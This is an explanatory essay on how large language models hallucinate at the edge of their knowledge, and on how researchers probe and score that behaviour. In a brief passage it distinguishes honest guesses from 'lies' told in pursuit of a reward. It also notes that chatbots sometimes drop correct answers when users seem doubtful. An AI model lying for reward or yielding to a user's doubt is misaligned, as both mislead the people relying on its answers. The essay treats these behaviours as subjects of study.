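# Hallucination in large language models at the edge of their knowledge, and how it compares with human confabulation

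## What does it mean for a language model to answer beyond what it knows?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, sometimes answer a factual question with a fluent, specific and false statement, which researchers call a hallucination. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked these three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025, and all three hallucinated. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not spell PGGB, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

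Kalai and colleagues used PGGB to mean the Production Guild of Great Britain, and geneticists know it as the PanGenome Graph Builder, the software behind *Building pangenome graphs* (2024). A person who knew neither meaning would most likely have said so or asked where the letters came from, but each of the three chatbots gave a different expansion.

### Where a model's facts come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

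p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Because the procedure involves randomness, the same question can get different answers. The procedure also doesn't require the model to have the answer before it produces the first word. After "PGGB stands for", some continuation will always be more probable than the rest, even if the model doesn't know what the letters mean.

Developers build these models in two stages. Pretraining adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, so that the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns this text predictor into an assistant using examples of good answers, human preferences between answers, and rewards for correct solutions. The facts the model retains from either stage are spread through its parameters, and nobody can read them off as a list.

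Many current systems can also look things up. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish "parametric" models, which rely on their parameters alone, from models that use a search engine or another tool while answering. Text in the conversation can supply information too. For example, Anthropic's standing instructions for its model Claude Opus 5 include a notice about recent export controls. The notice, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, explains that "Claude knows about them only from this notice" because the events came after its training data ended. The problem of answering beyond one's knowledge is clearest when a model has none of this help and must answer from its parameters.

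### When does a model know a fact?

The simplest test credits a model with a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge*, a model may answer Berlin there and still answer Hamburg after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". They examined what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a model. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but requires a belief to cohere with other beliefs. A model that knew something in this sense would also accept whatever follows from it and nothing that contradicts it, a standard few people would meet. Robert Nozick's definition, as Fierro and colleagues render it, sets a weaker condition on the belief but also requires a justification. Both definitions exclude lucky guesses, Sartwell's because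 a guess is not a belief and Nozick's because a guess has no justification. A test that counts only right answers, however, will credit a model that picks birthdays at random with knowledge about once in 365 tries.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test that works on commercial models whose parameters outsiders cannot inspect. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each fact, eight times per question. They say a model *encodes* a fact if it gets the fact right more than half the time in at least one setting where it is given the original passage up to the missing name or date. It *knows* the fact only if it gets each of four ordinary questions right more than half the time. These questions vary the wording and ask about the fact in both directions. Suppose the fact is that the band Oasis played its first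 gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can say where Oasis first played, but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, may encode the fact without knowing it.

By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without first working through intermediate steps. The encoding figure is high partly because the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text. It would surely be lower for facts from obituaries or the minutes of town meetings. Still, a model can give a wrong answer even when it has learned the fact.

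A model's knowledge therefore has no single sharp boundary. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines three nested sets of facts: those a model gets right in every phrasing tested, those it gets right in at least one phrasing, and all those that people know and can put as a question and answer. Someone who asks once, in their own words, needs the fact to be in the first set. In practice, then, the knowledge boundary is the line between the questions a model can answer reliably from what it learned and those it cannot.

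A language model's knowledge is always limited, because its training text is finite, much of what that text contains appears only once, and a fixed number of parameters has to hold all of it. More text and more parameters expand what the model knows, but they do not by themselves make it better at recognising whether it knows the answer to a question. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions so far has come from expanding what models know.

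### Questions on the far side

The most ordinary case is a question about a rare fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Yona and colleagues give the similar example of asking which American television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first appeared on. Somebody has written the answer down, and a larger model, or one trained on different data, might have learned it.

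Every model's training data also ends at some date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2023 for Claude Opus 3. An answer that was right when training ended, such as who holds an office, may have become wrong since, and nothing in the parameters marks the change. A model's answers can also be more out of date than its official cutoff suggests. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cites work in which Llama 2, with training data up to 2022, tended to answer with information from earlier years such as 2019.

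More training data would not supply the answers to questions about invented people and things. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who asks a model for the capital of Freedonia, the country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. The model replies "Freedstadt" and adds a population of two million. To do better, a model has to recognise the name as fictional or, if the user has just made it up, as unfamiliar.

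Questions with a false premise are a different case, because the model may have every fact it needs. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) borrows an example from psychology, the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The right response is to correct the question.

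Some questions can't be answered by anyone, such as what a person's birthday is when no source records it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, concludes from this that accuracy will never reach 100%, regardless of a model's size or its search and reasoning abilities. Other questions are unanswerable because the user left something out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The PGGB question partly belongs in this group, because the letters have at least two real meanings and the question came without context.

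### Which errors count as hallucinations

Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source text, and then to research on automatic summaries, where it covered anything the source document did not support, even if it happened to be true. Once people began asking models about the world without supplying a document, the meaning shifted towards factual falsehood, though the older use survives. If an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and a model writes in its summary that the company beat it, many researchers call that an "intrinsic" hallucination. The model had the fact in front of it, so the error isn't evidence about the limits of its knowledge. The relevant error at those limits is an "extrinsic" hallucination, a false answer about the world that a model states as fact.

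Several other failures can look the same to a reader. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish guesses beyond what the model knows from common misconceptions that a model repeats consistently because they were in its training text, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They argue that different mechanisms produce these errors and that one label for all of them is unhelpful. The distinction from deception is perhaps the most important for a lay reader. A deceptive answer departs from what the model has reason to treat as true, whereas a model that guesses a birthday may have no true date to conceal.

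Researchers disagree about whether reasoning errors are hallucinations. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, but the correct answer is 1. Kalai and colleagues count this as a hallucination, while Yona and colleagues exclude reasoning errors from their definition. The narrower definition is better suited to studying knowledge limits, because the word itself contains everything needed for the count. The model probably miscounts because it processes tokens rather than letters.

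Some researchers have proposed narrower categories of false answers about the world. Farquhar and colleagues focus on wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, the correct protein variant, and sometimes G12D. They call such errors "confabulations", a disputed borrowing from the study of human memory. Kim and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a confident wrong answer that no rephrasing, change of instruction or change of randomness setting will correct. They would class the sotorasib error as a "semantic illusion", because the model sometimes gives the right answer. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers, so the usage has not settled even within one research group. "Arbitrary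 error" is a safer name for what Farquhar and colleagues describe.

The other narrow definition depends on wording. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a *confident* error, meaning incorrect information given without appropriate qualification. Under this definition, a model that wrongly answers "possibly 15 June, but I'm not sure" has made a mistake but has not hallucinated. Kim and colleagues take a similar view. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work.

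An answer can be both arbitrary and confident. Arbitrariness concerns how much the answers vary when someone repeats the question, while confidence, in this definition, concerns how the model words each answer. The three birthdays were both arbitrary and confident, because the model gave a different date each time and expressed no doubt. A misconception that a model repeats flatly every time is confident but not arbitrary.

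### Abstention, calibration and discrimination

A model can often abstain instead of giving a false answer. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, as a response that refrains from answering directly. This includes saying "I don't know", pointing out a false premise, or asking for missing information, such as a dog's weight.

To abstain when it should, a model, or a system built around it, needs a score for how likely each answer is to be right. The score may be a percentage that the model states, a probability computed from its tokens, or a measure of how much repeated answers agree in meaning, such as semantic entropy.

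*Calibration* is how well the score matches the facts on average. When a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, case by case. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its score is the same for right and wrong answers.

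The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The model that always gives 60% ties on every comparison, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A second model answers the same 100 questions and gets the same 60 right, but its confidence varies. It states 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right. It too is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.81. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, its errors fall from 40 to 5, but it also withholds 15 correct answers. The model that always states 60% can't reduce its errors this way without withholding every answer, because any cut-off treats all its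 answers the same.

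## How do people find the limits of what a model knows?

Researchers need many questions with known answers to measure calibration or discrimination, but most people who want to find a chatbot's limits just ask it a few odd questions. In the best-known test of this kind, published in *The Economist* in June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, asked nonsense questions to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020.

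### Carrying the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt

In *Techno feudalism, here we come*, on a web forum, steeznson later reposted nine of Hofstadter and Bender's exchanges with GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. When they asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it answered 13 October 2017. It gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes, and answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. When they asked why President Obama doesn't have a prime number of friends, it answered that he isn't a prime number.

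Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea. He argued, roughly, that anyone who has the concepts of a bridge and a country can see, without looking for a date, that bridges don't get carried across countries. GPT-3 supplied a date as fluently as it would for a real event, so he concluded that it wasn't using any such concepts. In his view, it had only a vast amount of absorbed text to draw on, and where the text ran out it babbled without registering that it was babbling. He thought most users miss this because they never ask anything that would expose it.

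Some nonsense questions used to test models make more sense than others. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) distinguishes pure nonsense, such as "settling dog transparent", from odd sentences that make sense in the right context. The question about walking across the English Channel has something like a real answer, about 11 hours, because a Sudanese refugee walked almost the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015. The Golden Gate Bridge could cross Egypt in a children's story, and a model trained to continue text of every kind may be continuing such a story when it answers a question about the crossing.

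The weak step in Hofstadter's argument is inferring what GPT-3 was unable to do from what it did. People writing answers usually accept the question as asked, and nothing in Hofstadter's questions suggested that GPT-3 could object.

### "Yo be real"

Within ten days, rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, had written a new prompt instructing GPT-3 to answer questions about things that actually happened and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. rictic flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense, and reported that GPT-3 reliably distinguished Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions from sensible ones.

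The phrase came from a 2020 experiment described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. Without any such instruction, GPT-3 answered "How many bonks are in a quoit?" with "three". With the instruction and two examples, the most likely first word of its reply was "yo", at 36%. The second most likely was "A", at 17.5%, and when the tester forced that word, GPT-3 went on to write that a quoit has two bonks. GPT-3 could give either kind of reply, and the prompt changed which one it gave.

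With a longer list of examples, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It also rejected half the sensible questions it had no way of answering, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast the day she met Julius Caesar. At one point it called "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense. The tester noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible "How" questions, and got a sensible answer.

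An instruction like this also gives something away, because it announces that some of the questions will be nonsense. In terms of odds,

odds after reading the question = odds before × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how much likelier the wording would be if the question were nonsense. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is nonsense in ordinary text. To become 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense (odds of 4 to 1), a reader needs evidence with a strength of about 40,000. If the prompt suggests that a third of the questions will be nonsense, a strength of 8 is enough. Crude clues could supply that much, for instance two words that rarely occur together. GPT-3 could therefore have passed rictic's test without any grasp of why bridges stay where they are.

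The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and predicted that it would reject questions that were meaningful but unusual. His prompt allowed three responses and gave one example of each: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "Yo be real" for pure nonsense.

GPT-3 was odd in how it sorted Davis's questions into those it could answer, those it couldn't, and nonsense. It replied "Yo be real", dismissing the question as nonsense, when he asked whether there are as many Muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine Muses and eight planets) and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license,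 and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It correctly said it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother and correctly dismissed the question about the name of Amos's pet lobster. It attempted only seven answers and got five right. Davis judged GPT-3 to be better than chance on a very small sample, but "certainly not reliable".

He also reran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt, which didn't mention "I don't know". GPT-3 then gave wrong answers to the questions it had declined before. The same gap in knowledge led to either an abstention or a false answer, depending on whether the prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply.

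Hofstadter and Bender were right that GPT-3, by default, made up an answer when given a bare question. But rictic showed that this default understated the model's ability, and Davis showed that the ability was cruder than rictic's questions had made it look. None of them could tell from the answers alone whether GPT-3 had concepts. Prompting still matters for later models. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt made models abstain more often but did not fix their inability to reason about uncertainty.

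### Do current models still fall for nonsense?

The original questions have stopped working. In the thread where steeznson reposted them, another user asked the free version of ChatGPT all nine. It replied that Egypt has never crossed the bridge, that fried eggs don't eat, and that nobody can walk across a body of water. The user had given ChatGPT standing instructions to be "more boring and useful", so this was not quite its default behaviour. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reports a June 2023 interview in which Hofstadter described his earlier beliefs being overturned.

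Nonsense that sounds professional is harder to spot. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, describes BullshitBench v2, a test by Peter Gostev with 100 questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly pushed back on 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 on 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 37% and GPT-4o mini on 2%. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. Gostev, posting as petergpt, added the chat version of GPT-5.5 to *BullshitBench v2* in May 2026. It clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partially recognized the problem in 39 and accepted 27.

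A pseudonymous critique, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, objects that the score mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a blunt style of refusal. This seems fair, because a model that points out the flaw and then tries to help anyway gets only partial credit. GPT-5.5's 27 acceptances are therefore better evidence that it missed the flaw than its 66 failures to push back clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also one of the three graders, though this is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 40 points.

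### Invented names

More deliberate probes try to isolate one thing at a time. Asking about an invented name, for example, tests whether a model recognises that it has learned nothing about it. Jung and Gonen (2026) built the largest test of this kind, *PhantomBench*, by recombining pieces of real terms and names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and conference titles yielded "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left 62,411 invented terms and names.

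Jung and Gonen asked six small open models about invented things and counted every reply that did not abstain as a hallucination. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what the thing meant, and 16.2% when asked whether it existed. A question about meaning presupposes that there is a meaning, much as Hofstadter and Bender's question presupposed a first trip across Egypt. Rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. All six models are far behind the best current ones, but Jung and Gonen report that frontier models also failed to abstain on some inventions.

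A low hallucination rate in these figures may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer, because models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Some of the invented terms can also be understood from their parts. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model that explains the phrase that way has not made a serious error.

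An invented name also has to be absent from the web to test what a model does when it knows nothing. In the blog post *Today's Bracton's Sister BS from our friends in AI*, the legal historian GS (2024) describes how Microsoft's Copilot reported that Judith Bracton was the first person to swim the English Channel, accompanied by Henry III's polar bear. GS had made this up as satire in earlier posts. Copilot was repeating a source, so its error shows that it took satire literally, not that it guessed when it knew nothing.

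### False premises

A question with a false premise tests whether a model checks what it is asked against what it knows. The tester has to establish that the model has the relevant knowledge in order to interpret a failure. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) includes questions such as when the American astronaut Louis Armstrong walked on the Moon. It also uses reworded questions to check whether GPT-3 had the facts it needed to spot the error.

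Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested models with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is solvable, and the other is identical except for a change that makes it impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the left end 2.84 mm *lower*. The models had to finish by reporting "solved" or "cannot solve", with no warning in the prompt that a problem might be flawed.

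GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Models that solved more problems weren't always better at rejecting impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 solvable problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only seven of the impossible problems and GPT-5.5 rejected 28. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible problems, but it would have received undeserved credit for this if it hadn't also been tested on solvable versions of the problems. It rejected 14 of those too, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

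Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. The model stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 it then solved a corrected version of the problem and reported "solved". A program that read only the final status would have counted these as failures to notice the flaw. Yang and Wang later gave four models from one provider the option "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the solvable ones. As with Davis's three answers, the available replies changed what the models appeared to know.

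### Later events and obscure facts

One way to find the limits of a model's knowledge is to ask about unpredictable events from after its training ended, because the answers cannot be in its parameters. The 2020 experiment with GPT-3 included a question about who won the World Series of 2055, and GPT-3 named the New York Yankees. Predictable events make weaker tests because people can work out the answers in advance. Davis asked whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, and GPT-3 correctly answered yes, but it also answered yes for 7 April. The events should also come from well after the official cutoff, since a developer's standing instructions may mention some recent news.

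Questions about rare facts test the boundary between what a model learned and what it didn't. People can write good ones about their own field or life, where they can spot errors that a stranger would miss. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) gave about thirty model versions the same prompt, "biography of Martin Monperrus", and marked the results himself. Thirteen versions made no errors. Grok 4 made nine, including awards he never won, and several models gave the wrong year or university for his doctorate. Newer models were not always more accurate, as a preview of Gemini 3 Pro made four errors and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none.

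Counting only errors favours models that write little, so a fairer score would also count correct statements. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote one eight times as long with at least ten errors. One version of Qwen wrote that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus points out that this is true, but the response gave him no biography.

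### Asking again and pushing back

Repeating a question exposes arbitrary errors, such as the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Each attempt should begin in a new conversation and use the model's normal randomness setting, because a setting of zero hides most of the variation. Repetition will not expose a misconception that the model gives every time. Rewording the question, or asking it in reverse as Calderon and colleagues did, catches some answers that depend on the phrasing.

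A tester can ask "Are you sure?" or request a source, then see whether the model changes its answer. The result is hard to interpret, because chatbots sometimes abandon a correct answer when the user seems doubtful. The tester therefore has to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones, and see whether the model gives up the wrong ones more readily.

Earlier turns in a conversation also influence later ones. *A Case Report On The "A.I. Locked-In Problem"* (2022) describes a session in which GPT-3 correctly called Justin Bieber a Canadian singer, songwriter and actor, then gave the same description of Selena Gomez, who is American. After a restart, it got both right. If Hofstadter and Bender asked their questions in a single session, the first absurd answer may have made further absurd answers more likely.

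### How a probe goes wrong

The most common mistake is asking a question only once. If a model answers a question falsely 20% of the time, a single attempt will miss the problem four times out of five, and ten attempts will miss it about one time in nine. Even ten correct answers in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an error rate of about one in four. Results from larger tests can also fail to replicate. Yang and Wang found two cases in which a newer version of a model rejected more impossible problems than an older version, but only one of these differences appeared again when they repeated the test.

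Many published failures also come without the full prompt or settings. The reposted versions of Hofstadter and Bender's exchanges don't show what, if anything, came before the questions. Such details can matter a lot. On the hard drive question, adding two examples to the prompt changed the model's answer from "yo be real" to a correct one.

Web search also complicates testing, because a chatbot that looks something up is being tested on finding and reading a page, not on what it learned in training. In the comments on *Chain of thought hallucination?*, a Language Log blog post, a baseball researcher describes asking chatbots about an obscure player whose only online biography he wrote himself. Perplexity, which searches the web, generally found the biography but summarised it erratically, while ChatGPT didn't find it and made things up. A user can also believe that a model has read something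 when it hasn't. Willison's *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* describes how Patel, the editor of The Verge, gave ChatGPT a link to one of his articles. The site blocked ChatGPT from opening it, and ChatGPT invented a summary.

Testers can avoid this by using the interface for software developers, with search turned off, as Monperrus and many researchers do. But then they aren't testing the product most people use. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots this way, OpenAI objected that the charity had not tested the typical consumer version of ChatGPT. Google made a similar complaint and added that the Gemini models were out of date. The developer interface is still the right choice for studying what a model learned in training.

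Finally, a question becomes a less reliable test once people publish it, because models may be trained on it. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) warns that GPT-3 may have been trained on famous psychology problems. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. When the researchers changed the problem so that the bat cost $1.00 more than *the bat*, which is impossible, GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. Jung and Gonen publish their procedure along with the names, so that anyone can generate new names if the published ones end up in training data.

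Leakage of test questions into training data makes it hard to tell whether models have improved. The blogger Scott Alexander retested six prompts that an early GPT-3 had failed and found that a newer version passed four. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the developers might have added the published examples to their secret training data. Davis, who wrote the original prompts with Marcus, pointed out that Alexander had retested only the failures, so he couldn't have detected any answers that had got worse. Such a retest can also show improvement by chance, because a model that gets every question right half the time will pass about half of its earlier failures without having improved. When Davis reran the full set, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had got worse.

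## How often do current models guess when they do not know?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built the test and published only a tenth of its 6,000 questions to stop developers from training on the rest. In autumn 2026 the company's figures for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. A rate of 59% does not mean that the model got 59% of the questions wrong.

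### How the test works

GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. They cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One is how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off when burned, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place. Questions with several possible answers had to be narrowed or dropped. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

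Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested each one on models from several developers to make sure the final set was hard. The models had to answer without search or other tools. The researchers prompted them to give only the answer and to say clearly if they didn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". They describe this as an instruction to answer only when confident, but the prompt doesn't specify how confident a model should be.

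Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each reply. On the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

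hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy measures how much the model knows. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. The Omniscience Index combines the two by adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer, and it runs from −100 to 100. This scoring builds on SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test. Declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points, so answering improves a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

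### What the first results meant

In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high effort setting, which makes it reason longer before answering, answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate is the share of the remaining 61% of questions that it answered wrongly, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions (0.81 × 61%). It declined or partly answered the other 12%. Its Omniscience Index was therefore about 39 − 49 = −10.

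Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. It gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, so its Index was about −6. Haiku therefore outscored GPT-5 despite answering fewer than half as many questions correctly.

When Haiku did answer, though, it was no more reliable than GPT-5. Excluding partly correct answers, about 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. Haiku reached this level by declining most of the questions, and it would presumably have gotten most of those wrong if it had tried them. GPT-5 declined so few that its answers were only slightly more reliable than if it had answered everything.

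Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the Index, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. In practice, no model declined more than 58% of the questions. Larger open models usually knew more but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

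### Rates in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test in October. The new version drops the published questions and those that had become too easy, adds new ones, and revises questions that were ambiguous or wrong. It has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it than on the old version.

The table below combines figures from three Artificial Analysis pages. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), those for GPT-6.2 Astra from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 from the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Figures marked "about" and those in the last two columns are calculated from the published ones.

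| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% | 9–14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% |

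The Index equals accuracy minus the percentage of all questions answered wrongly. Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and an Index of 67, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, or 57% of the 21% that it didn't get right. Rounding in the published figures could move the 57% by about six points either way. Opus 5.5 has an Index of 48 and gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't get right, which implies an accuracy of about 65%. The company states only that GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is second to Fable 5.2's, so it falls between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

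The models with the lowest rates also declined to answer most often. Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only about one question in 50, but left half the questions unanswered or only partly answered. Fable 5.2 was wrong about six times as often but gave far more right answers, so its Index was 21 points higher.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. Before the October revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. Artificial Analysis recorded Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model at the time, at 67%.

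### How much should a wrong answer cost?

Two models can have almost the same Index but differ widely in how often they are right and wrong. On the old questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon an Index of 42 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, an Index of 43. Argon was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on about 7.5%, while GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, was right on 63% and wrong on about 19%.

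Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer cancels out half a right one, GPT-6 Astra scores about 54 and Argon about 46. If each cancels out three right answers, as it might for a lawyer who would have to explain an invented fact to a judge, Argon scores about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. The company's penalty of one point per wrong answer is a reasonable middle position, but the data can't determine which penalty is correct.

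The old questions also give a rough measure of progress. GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of them in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra on about 19% in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra knew more answers and declined more often when it didn't know. Either change alone would have reduced the share of wrong answers to about 30%, so the two contributed about equally. For these two models, this somewhat qualifies the view of Yona and colleagues that most progress on factual questions has come from expanding what models know.

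### A high rate is not proof of poor calibration

A perfectly calibrated model could have a hallucination rate of almost 50%, so a rate of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model is poorly calibrated. Suppose a model is given 100 questions and has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60, a 60% chance on each of another 20 and a 10% chance on each of the last 20. Its confidence matches these chances, and it answers whenever its confidence is above 50%, which is the best strategy for the Omniscience Index. On average it will get 66 questions right and 14 wrong, and decline 20. Its hallucination rate is 14/34, or 41%.

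If the same model answers only when it is 90% sure, it will get 54 right and 6 wrong, and decline 40. Its rate falls to 13% and its Index falls from 52 to 48, although its knowledge and calibration haven't changed. The prompt doesn't specify which of these policies to follow, so part of the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 may come from different readings of the same instruction. Measuring calibration would require each model's confidence in each answer, which the three scores don't include.

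The phrase "when it does not know" is also only approximate. The hallucination rate leaves out every right answer, so it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. It also counts misconceptions learned from the training text as guesses.

### Two figures for the same model

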